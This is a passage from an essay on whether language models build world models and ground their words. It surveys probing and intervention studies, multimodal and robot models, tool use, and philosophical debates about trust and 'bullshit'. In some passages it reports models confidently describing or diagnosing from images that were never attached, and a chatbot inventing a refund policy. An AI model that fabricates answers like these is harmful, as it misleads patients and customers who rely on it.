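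This is the strongest evidence in the debate that next-token prediction can produce a world model. The record of moves stayed the same, so a network that only matched familiar sequences to familiar replies would have kept choosing moves that fit the original board. The network also can't have memorised what follows an impossible position. The edit was necessary because a network can encode the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer version of the network encoded the board but didn't use it to choose moves, whereas a four-layer version did.

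Even the full network seems to combine its internal representation of the board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the board. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking which of them the opponent's discs surround. But editing the representation still changed the network's moves late in the game, which suggests it was still using the board.

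For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven larger language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They concluded that all seven had also learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

### What a program does between input and output

Bender and Koller conceded that a model could learn what code means from unit tests, but only if its designer equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a model without this built-in ability. They used Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Each training text showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program, a series of commands such as "move" and "turnRight". The model learned only to predict the next token.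 Given new pairs of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

The texts never showed where the robot was partway through a program. Yet while the model was writing, a probe could read from the model's internal state which way the robot would be facing, how far it would have moved and whether an obstacle would be in front of it, with a combined score of 79%.

Perhaps the model had recorded only the commands, and the probe had learned what they do. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the commands' meanings, so that "turnRight", for example, moved the robot forward, and trained a new probe to read where the robot would then be. If the model's state were only a list of commands, a probe should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The score fell to 67%. A more powerful probe narrowed the gap, scoring 82% with the original meanings and 76% with the new ones, which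 makes the result less clear-cut. Unlike Li and colleagues, who edited the board inside their model, Jin and Rinard didn't edit the robot's position. Their experiment therefore shows that the model has information about what its program does, but not that it uses this information to write the program.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence that a model has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the position, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

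In their main experiment, they trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and the direction to take at each intersection. Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after simulated traffic changed the distances, and some on random wandering. Nearly every turn the models proposed was possible, and a probe could read the current intersection from their internal states more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

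Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes to the same intersection. If two drivers are at the same corner and heading for the same place, the same onward routes are open to both, however they got there. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations in both cases. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other possible turns, chosen at random:

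| Training routes | Treated two routes to the same place alike | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the wandering model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips don't explain this, because a map reconstructed from true routes, with errors added at the rate the model made them, was much closer to the real Manhattan.

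The training data made a large difference. A model trained only on shortest routes had no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn, so training never penalised it for being unable to recover. In the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed, but a version trained on championship games failed to recognise most cases in which different openings led to the same board. Experts avoid most of the positions that would expose a shortcut. Medical writing probably resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because doctors mostly record sensible treatment of recognisable illnesses.

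Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, followed up on the Othello work by retraining a network to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards contained mistakes, but often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had apparently kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. What it kept was still useful for other tasks. After retraining, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

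### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

The same 2025 paper also tests whether a model can get from predicting orbits to the law behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet, but its estimates for other cases were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of these estimates. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass. This formula leaves out the planet's distance from the Sun. When the estimates came from a simple method that had access to the planets'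 true positions, velocities and masses, the program found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But a program that searches for formulas will return one even if the estimates follow no law, so it may be safer to conclude that the model had no usable law of force. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The prompt listed a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked for the remaining values. Most answers were poor.

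In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure largely to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so neighbouring points started out no more alike than points on opposite sides of the Sun. Even after training, a probe recovered coordinates from the tokens' embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model couldn't compute the distances it needed to work out forces.

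Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's force. The equation of motion suggests why. With the Sun at the origin and a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

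r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

In this equation, r(t) is the planet's position and M is the Sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the Sun. A model that can use only the two most recent positions can't fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, so it needs something like the last term, which comes from the force of gravity.

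Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show which method a model uses. The ellipse describes the orbit correctly, and is a shortcut only if we also want to know something it doesn't describe, such as the force. These transformers were also trained only on coordinates. A language model doesn't have to rediscover gravity, because textbooks state the law and explain how to apply it.

### A grid the model encodes but can't use

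Language models can also form a map from the prompt alone. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", to the cells of a grid. They took a random walk from cell to neighbouring cell and wrote down the words in order. As Google's Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 read more of the walk, their internal states for the words gradually took on the arrangement of the grid.

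The models could continue the walk if it ran directly into their own reply. If the same walk was in the user's message and the model had to name a valid next word in its reply, it often failed, even though its internal states reflected the grid at least as well. Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two cells below it, and asked them to apply it to another word. On a four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but had trouble using the grid they had encoded. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert" for the task.

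Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found that after a long walk, Gemma 2 gave higher scores to neighbouring words than to others, even along paths that the walk hadn't taken. This doesn't contradict the point above, because a model can use a representation for one task but not another, and they tested only whether Gemma 2 could continue the walk, which Lepori and colleagues' models could also do.

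GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Two of the Gemini models made no errors, or almost none, when given the coordinates. These models date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 handle grids.

The way training presents facts may partly explain this. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 places and withheld some facts that followed from the others. For example, if stepping left from place 2 leads to place 1, and right undoes left, then stepping right from place 1 must lead to place 2. Models that predicted one step at a time learned the facts they were trained on but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. They often answered as if a step right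 led wherever a step left did. When the researchers hid the intermediate places, so that the models had to work out where two steps would lead, accuracy on three kinds of rule averaged 96%.

The same researchers found a similar effect in small language models they trained on family relations. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" were right only 1% of the time about facts that the texts implied but didn't state. Sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" raised this to 73% for grandparents and 45% for successors and predecessors. Neither wording taught the models to infer children from parents. If a parent can have several children, knowing that Ines is Dana's parent isn't enough to identify all of Ines's children.

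The design of the network also matters. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to judge which actions are possible after a given series of actions. Ordinary planning software could then reach new goals using rules extracted from the results. Standard transformers failed on long series, but a version that gives priority to the most recent relevant action did not.

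### Familiar answers and correct definitions

Some shortcuts can be detected from a model's answers alone. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable English and 13% of the time when it was improbable. The rule is equally easy to apply in both cases, so GPT-4 must have been relying partly on which sentences are probable. This kind of error would be dangerous in medicine, where a model might mistake an unusual set of findings for the common illness they resemble.

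*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), describes a different kind of failure. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. For example, GPT-4o could explain the ABAB rhyme scheme and then complete a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept, because people who misunderstand it usually get the definition wrong too. If models misunderstand in other ways, a test designed for people can overrate them. These failures are all within language, so they are failures of inferential competence and would count as such even if reference didn't matter.

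### Proofs for new problems

Failures like these once made it plausible that language models only recombine pieces of memorised text. But models have solved new mathematical problems, which such recombination can't fully explain.

In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of its six problems. Contestants must write full proofs, and the contest's official graders marked the model's answers. Lepori and colleagues count competition mathematics among the tasks that once seemed out of reach for language models.

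The organisers set new problems each year, so the model can't simply have retrieved finished solutions. It is also unlikely to have stitched the proofs together from passages that often occur near each other, because a single false step can invalidate a long proof, however natural it sounds.

Every proof rearranges known symbols and theorems, as a defender of the recombination view could point out, but this is equally true of proofs by human mathematicians. It also doesn't explain how the model finds one of the very few arrangements that work. Whatever selects that arrangement must be sensitive to which statements follow from which.

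Sceptics about reference can accept all this. A proof connects statements with other statements. An olympiad problem reaches the model already in words and symbols, so solving it doesn't require recognising an object or judging whether an equation suits a particular piece of apparatus. In Marconi's terms, this success shows strong inferential competence but doesn't test referential competence. Conceptual role semantics also works best in mathematics, so its defenders would predict such success, and Harnad needn't deny it.

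Success in mathematics doesn't show that a model tracks everyday situations equally well. During post-training, developers can use a proof checker or a known answer to decide when to reward a model's mathematics, but they have no comparable way to check most statements about a patient.

### Deciding a particular case

Whether models track situations or use shortcuts may therefore have no general answer. Othello-GPT, when trained on random games, uses an internal representation of the board, while a similar network trained on shortest routes gets lost after one wrong turn. A language model might follow a chess game reliably but lose track of a patient's tablets, or the reverse. Researchers can settle a given case with three kinds of test.

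**Intervention.** Researchers with access to the model's internal states could look for a part that encodes the patient's use of losartan and change it to encode ramipril, without changing the conversation. If the model uses that part, its list of her medicines and its advice about coughs should change. Its other answers should stay the same.

The researchers could test transfer by asking the model to use the same information for a different purpose. After the conversation, it might have to calculate when her tablets will run out, or spot that a letter from the hospital lists the wrong drug. Lepori and colleagues' models failed a test of this kind, although they had encoded the grid.

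To test whether a model is tracking a patient's situation, researchers could add unexpected turns to the conversation. The patient might correct a date, go back to her old tablets for two days or mention her husband's tablets. Researchers should include sequences of events that are rare in medical records, since those are where a model is most likely to still rely on a shortcut after training. Altered versions of medical exam questions test diagnosis in a similar way.

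Only intervention shows how a model arrives at its answers, and outsiders usually can't carry it out on the leading commercial models. Anyone can test transfer and changed conditions, and these tests often matter more for deciding whether to rely on a model. They can also give conflicting results. The Manhattan model that learned from random wandering recognised only half the cases in which two routes led to the same place, yet it gave valid directions 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. It could reasonably be used for directions, but not to draw a map of the city.

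## Whether images, tools and action change the answer

Most of the networks in the last section learned from one kind of sequence, such as game moves, street directions or text. Developers usually train the assistants people use in late 2026 on pictures as well as text, and often on sound. They also reward the assistants for answers that a program can check and connect them to tools that fetch fresh information. Robot makers train related models on camera images and arm movements. These additions supply much of what sceptics said text lacked, but a model may have a source of information and not use it.

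### Words learned through a child's camera

Developers commonly add vision to a language model by starting with an image encoder, a separate network that turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these into the same format as token embeddings, and the language model learns to use them through further training, usually on questions about pictures. This could add sensorimotor grounding by linking "jaundice" to the look of yellowed eyes. It answers Harnad's complaint that a machine with only symbols is like a learner with only a dictionary. It could also give the model some referential competence, for example by letting it pick out the patient with jaundice from photographs.

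Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, showed that a network can learn some of these links from very little experience. They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. This gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned frames into lists of numbers and another did the same for utterances. Training then made each frame more similar to the utterance heard with it than to other utterances:

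loss = −ln [exp(s(v, u)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(v, uⱼ)/τ)]

Here s is the similarity between a frame and an utterance, v is the frame, u is the utterance that went with it, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all the utterances in a batch. This is the penalty from next-token prediction, with utterances in place of tokens.

The model had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 concepts from the child's own surroundings. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that frames and utterances no longer matched, accuracy fell to 26.7%, about the same as guessing. The model trained on the unshuffled data was right only 34.7% of the time on photographs of single objects against a white background, which look quite unlike a child's living room.

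Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with recordings from three children. The best models scored 51%, 49% and 43% on frames from videos held back from training. For two of the children, accuracy on the white-background photographs was only 30% and 28%. The parents of the child whose model did worst often talked about things that weren't in view.

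A network of this kind has the opposite strengths to a text-only model. It can find a ball in a picture but could hardly explain what a ball is for, because its language network in the 2024 study only averages the words of an utterance. The study does show that a model can learn to link a common word to what its referent looks like without anything built in for language. Harnad would still object that the model never handled a ball. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours and leave out what the child did with its body.

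### Answering without looking

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from non-existent medical images. It tended to diagnose illness, and its common answers included melanoma and a dangerous type of heart attack. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, such a model could still give her an alarming diagnosis.

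Four models also kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on six standard tests when the pictures were missing. The medical tests were among the easiest to pass without pictures. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat both the leading models and the average radiologist, though it had never received an X-ray.

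That last result is stronger evidence about the test than about the other models, because a system that can't see the pictures can beat radiologists only if the wording gives answers away. A model that scores well without pictures may still use them when it has them. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues selected 175 medical journal questions that clinicians agreed required the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, while guessing would get 20%. For 40 questions, they also swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers. They acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder. A model that ignored the pictures would also have kept choosing the old answers and scored far below 52%.

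Images matter more when models can't guess the answer from the text. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that on questions written to need the image, removing it cut six open models' accuracy to between 1% and 9%. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs so that the image conflicted with what the text would suggest. Shown a purple banana, six models usually reported the false colour, but slightly less often if the question called the object a banana. Models that take audio seem more easily misled by words. Xie and Alanwar describe a test with recordings in which, for instance, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult". Asked about the voice, twelve models answered according to the words 64% of the time.

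Ordinary training gives a model little reason to look when the question already predicts the answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that the best model that ignores the picture pays a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it by exactly this amount:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures uncertainty about the answer A, first given only the question Q and then given the picture V as well. Suppose a training set pairs many X-rays with the question of whether a lung has collapsed, and the answer is "no" for 99 in 100 (an invented figure). A model that always gives "no" a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.08 bits per question, and one that reads every X-ray perfectly has a loss of zero. Using the images can therefore lower the average loss by at most 0.08 bits, however much a correct reading matters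 to the patient with the collapsed lung. If half the lungs had collapsed, it could lower the loss by a full bit.

Training sets also rarely include missing or mismatched pictures, so models don't learn how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong pictures and trained models to decline to answer from them. This reduced the share of invalid pictures that drew an unsupported answer from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as somebody else's X-ray. After this training, one model also wrongly declined to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of valid pictures across four runs.

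### Whether seeing changes how a model reads

Even a model that uses pictures well might process text exactly as it did before it was trained on pictures. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested this by having models count the rectangles and trapeziums drawn by short programs, which drew the shapes line by line, with the lines in random order. The vision-trained models did far better when shown the finished drawing than when given the code. Given only the code, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and their internal states showed no more visual structure.

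Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of one model to produce, from the code alone, the internal states the original formed when given the drawing. The copy became better at counting, even with more shapes than it had trained on, though nothing in this training mentioned counting. So ordinary training had left useful visual information unused, at least on this one artificial task.

A month later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, reported what looks like the opposite. They subtracted a model's average internal state for images from its average state for text, which gives a direction v of length one. While the model worked on text-only problems, they removed that direction from its state h:

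h ← h − (h · v)v

Chameleon-7B's accuracy at following a route described in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. Nine of the ten models tested showed this kind of selective damage, and the tenth did too when the direction was computed differently.

Both findings can be true, because a model can depend on something it learned from vision training and still do no better than a model trained only on text. Zhang and colleagues show that vision-trained models depend on the direction, whereas Singh and colleagues asked whether vision training had made models better at a text task. Zhang and colleagues also found a weaker form of the dependence in text-only Qwen models, so some of this structure apparently came from text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), by Qin, Varghese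 and colleagues, takes a middle position. It found that vision-trained models often answered text questions about categories better, though what they knew about the categories had hardly changed.

### Rewards from a program

Bender and Koller's Java model was trained on the text of programs, without the results of running them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds results to the training. A model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In one common method, if two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so training strengthens each success in proportion to 0.75 and weakens each failure in proportion to 0.25.

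On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this kind of training could add referential grounding, because it keeps internal states that lead to correct results. When a program can check the answers, it also avoids relying on human raters who reward whatever sounds plausible. But a model can still reach a correct answer by a shortcut. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which models trained this way to answer questions about videos stopped using the videos, unless the researchers penalised the shortcut early enough.

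### Robots and their instructions

Harnad also requires a system to act on the things its words refer to. Recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, instructions, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. This training could give them sensorimotor grounding and, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, referential grounding too.

However, it matters how a robot learns. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes learning by copying demonstrations from learning by trial and error. A robot that copies learns to predict a demonstrator's next movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It doesn't find out during training what happens when it drops a cup. Harnad requires trial, error and correction, so a robot that only copies would not meet his standard, even though it has a body.

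The agent that Milano and Nolfi compared with language and vision models also learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations produced by a program. The close match with text-trained models came from comparing each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours. The agent and the large language models agreed on the single nearest neighbour for only about 5% of instructions, against 0.6% for random states. Milano and Nolfi caution that a similar arrangement doesn't establish causal grounding. Still, the coarse resemblance suggests that text can supply part of the organisation that action would.

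Robot models can act without using the words they are given, just as other models can answer without using pictures. Xie and Alanwar tested one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, in simulated scenes. Where one scene allowed ten different tasks, the robot carried out a swapped instruction 97% of the time. Where each task had its own arrangement of objects, it did the arrangement's usual task almost every time, whatever the swapped instruction said. Gibberish instructions worked as well as English ones. A second model, π0.5, carried out the swapped instruction in 28% of such cases and completed neither task in 42%. When each task had its own arrangement, an object's name had little or no influence on what OpenVLA-OFT's arm picked up, so the model can't have grounded the name.

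### A reading of 86%

Tools give a model a current connection to particular things. Suppose a hospital connects a language model to a pulse oximeter, a clip on Mrs Khan's finger that uses light to estimate how much of her haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. The model writes a request, other software fetches the reading, and "86%" appears in the text the model is processing. Healthy readings are usually at least 95%. The model writes, "Mrs Khan has hypoxia."

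Before anyone connected the oximeter, "hypoxia" already had a public history, relations to words like "haemoglobin" and whatever the model's training had given it. With the oximeter connected, the model's use of the word can also depend on the oxygen in Mrs Khan's blood. If her oxygen recovers, the next reading rises and the model should stop applying the word to her. This answers Cojocariu's objection that a model has only "causal ancestry", at least while the model keeps requesting readings. An old reading left in the conversation doesn't change with her oxygen, so it is like his map of Earth on Mars.

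The clip gives the model a live link to hypoxia, but the link is narrower than it looks, because hypoxia is a lack of oxygen in the tissues and the clip measures light. In carbon monoxide poisoning, a standard oximeter can show a normal figure while the tissues are short of oxygen, because it counts haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide as haemoglobin carrying oxygen. A model that only turns low readings into the word "hypoxia" would miss the poisoning, as an ordinary bedside alarm does. A model that has learned from text how the gas affects oximeters could question the normal reading, ask about a faulty heater and recommend a blood test.

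Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content: the language model, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use extended over time. If a nurse moves the clip to the patient in the next bed without updating the record, the 86% comes from that patient's blood, but the sentence is still about Mrs Khan because the record attaches her name to the reading. If her own oxygen is normal, the sentence is false. Its subject comes from the record, its evidence from the clip and its vocabulary from the model, so the claim about her present condition belongs to the whole system. The word "hypoxia", by contrast, would mean the same if the hospital disconnected the clip and a student asked the model to define it.

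None of this would persuade Searle. In 1980 he considered a robot with a camera and replied that the camera's signals would be just more Chinese symbols to the man in the room. The 86% reading also reaches the model as tokens. Harnad would want the system to act as well as receive readings. A system that adjusted the oxygen supply and learned from the results would come closer to meeting his demand, but no hospital would let it learn by trial and error on patients. If it practised on simulated lungs, he could object that it had acted only on a simulation.

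Teleosemanticists think a model's internal states get their functions from training. Plugging a sensor into a finished model therefore gives those states no new function, just as SayCan's robot gave none to its language model. If developers then trained the combined system and rewarded reports that later blood tests confirmed, some states would gain the function of tracking patients' oxygen. Externalists think the word referred to hypoxia even before the model had a sensor. On their view, the clip can still lead the model to write a true sentence about Mrs Khan instead of a false one.

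## Whether trust requires that the system mean what it says

A nurse who reads "Mrs Khan has hypoxia" on a screen has to decide whether to give oxygen. Theories of reference disagree about that sentence, but she can't use them to decide what to do. Many people think one side of the debate does settle the question. They argue that a language model only reproduces patterns of words, so nobody should trust it with a serious decision.

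### The missing premise

This conclusion follows only if a system must mean what it says to be reliable enough for serious decisions. A glass thermometer is a counterexample. Nurses have acted on its readings for more than a century, even though the liquid in the tube doesn't mean anything by rising.

Anyone who objects that the figures on the glass get their meaning from their maker concedes that meaning supplied by people is enough for reliance, and readers supply a model's sentences with at least what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. A better objection is that a thermometer does one simple thing and we know why it works, whereas a language model answers questions on any subject and nobody can explain how in comparable detail. But this difference concerns how we could know that the model is reliable, and it would remain even if somebody proved that the model's words refer.

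Understanding isn't enough for reliability either. From the 1890s until the 1970s, surgeons commonly treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it. They reasoned that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. They knew what "cancer" meant, but randomised trials later found that women lived just as long after smaller operations.

A defender of the argument could use a weaker premise, that a system without understanding is more likely to make mistakes. People who understand a subject usually do make fewer mistakes about it. Finding out whether the same is true of language models requires evidence about their mistakes, not just a theory of meaning.

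### Relying on Kant's walks

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), points out that we can rely on people we no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may keep buying there because they expect new security guards to deter poisoners. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

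Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, applies this distinction to medicine. In his examples, a burglar relies on a woman to leave her house at nine every Monday, as she has all month, but doesn't trust her to. A patient trusts the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Hatherley argues that nobody can trust an AI system in the patient's sense, because it has no motives and so can't have good will. Trusting a doctor also gives her an obligation, and we can blame her if she fails to meet it. When a system's wrong diagnosis kills a patient, we blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley would therefore prefer the European Union's experts to write about "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

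This argument doesn't depend on whether the system's words have meaning. A swindler's words refer to things as well as anyone's do, but he has no good will towards his victims. So even if externalists are right that a model's "jaundice" refers to jaundice, Hatherley's reasons for withholding trust still stand.

Some of Hatherley's critics use "trust" more broadly, to mean relying on something without monitoring it much. In that sense a patient can trust a pacemaker, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. But Baier's account also includes discretion, which matters for language models. When we trust someone with a thing we care about, we let her judge, within limits, how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, however kind his intentions. A thermometer has no discretion, but when a patient asks a model what to do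 about a rash, its reply may pursue one possible illness and leave out another, or fail to suggest seeing a doctor. No single accuracy figure covers all of that, so the model's reliability is harder to establish than a thermometer's.

### A record, a reason or somebody's word

If good will is out of the question, something else has to justify acting on a model's answer. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, think a record of reliable results can justify believing it. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy by a process nobody can follow. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, medical staff are justified in believing its results if the process gets them right most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

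- tests against known solutions and experimental data;
- checks on whether a result is an artefact of the way the program models the problem;
- the history of successful and failed uses;
- the judgement of experts.

Medicine already treats many drugs this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Hatherley quotes, similarly holds that a central concern must be how accurate a system is compared with the available alternatives. Hatherley disagrees with him about whether accuracy amounts to trustworthiness.

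A justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could say they were putting safety first.

People who don't think a good record is enough often ask for an explanation they can check. Durán and Jongsma reply that the explanation usually comes from a second program, such as one that draws a heat map over a photograph of a mole. The second program is as opaque as the first, so a doctor who finds its map convincing still has no good reason to think it shows how the first program reached its diagnosis. Yet they also count transparency as a further sign of reliability, which makes sense only if the explaining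 program has a good record too.

A language model's explanation of its answer is often more text from the same model. It may be a poor guide to how the model produced the answer and still be a good argument about the patient, which a doctor can assess for herself. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) makes a similar point about sources that don't care about truth. Landes imagines hiding his boredom in a gallery by remarking that the village in Monet's paintings of haystacks depicts both stasis and change. His companion examines the village and finds that it does. She has learned something because she could check his remark against the paintings. A programmer can likewise run a model's code. A patient can look up whether ramipril causes a cough, but she can't check whether her mole is a melanoma, which is the answer she most needs to be right.

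When a nurse asks a colleague which drug he gave, his answer is more than evidence, because he vouches for it and she can hold him to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs are not assertions and therefore aren't testimony. They leave open how people gain knowledge from such outputs, and whether someone who mistakes them for assertions is still justified in relying on them.

A thermometer gives knowledge without vouching for anything, which suggests an answer to the first question. The answer to the second depends on the person's reasons for believing the model. If a nurse believes it because her hospital has compared thousands of its answers with the facts, also thinking of it as a colleague does no harm. But if she believes it because "it wouldn't tell me that without checking", the mistake matters because her reason may be false.

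A system needn't answer for its claims, as long as somebody does. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors take responsibility for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they couldn't fully explain. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on a refund policy its chatbot invented, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal didn't need to work out what the chatbot meant. Liability doesn't make an answer true, and compensation comes after the harm, but liability does give the airline a reason to check what its chatbot tells people.

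### The charge of bullshit

A harsher version of the complaint about word patterns is that ChatGPT produces bullshit. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* takes its title from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They borrow the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead others away from it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true and tries to hide this. Hicks and his colleagues argue that designers built ChatGPT to produce convincing text, so it is indifferent to truth even when it is right. They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, which they think ChatGPT has only if certain disputed views of intention are correct.

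In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, the political theorist Andrew Routledge replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive, which chatbots don't have. Indifference to truth isn't enough, he says, because someone rehearsing lines from a play is also indifferent to their truth but isn't bullshitting. He adds that models track truth indirectly, just as a compass responds only to a magnetic field but helps people find geographic north. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

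The comparison is more useful than Routledge makes it. A compass needle points towards the magnetic pole, which lies some distance from the geographic one, so a compass is a bad guide to north in the high Arctic. Someone who knows how a compass works can predict this without going there.

Other philosophers have restated the charge so that it doesn't presuppose a mind. By one definition, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without checking whether the answer is true, so a model that first compares its answer with reference works would not be bullshitting. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats indifference to truth as something that can vary and proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure it. In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes dropping Frankfurt's approach and assessing the quality of what models produce.

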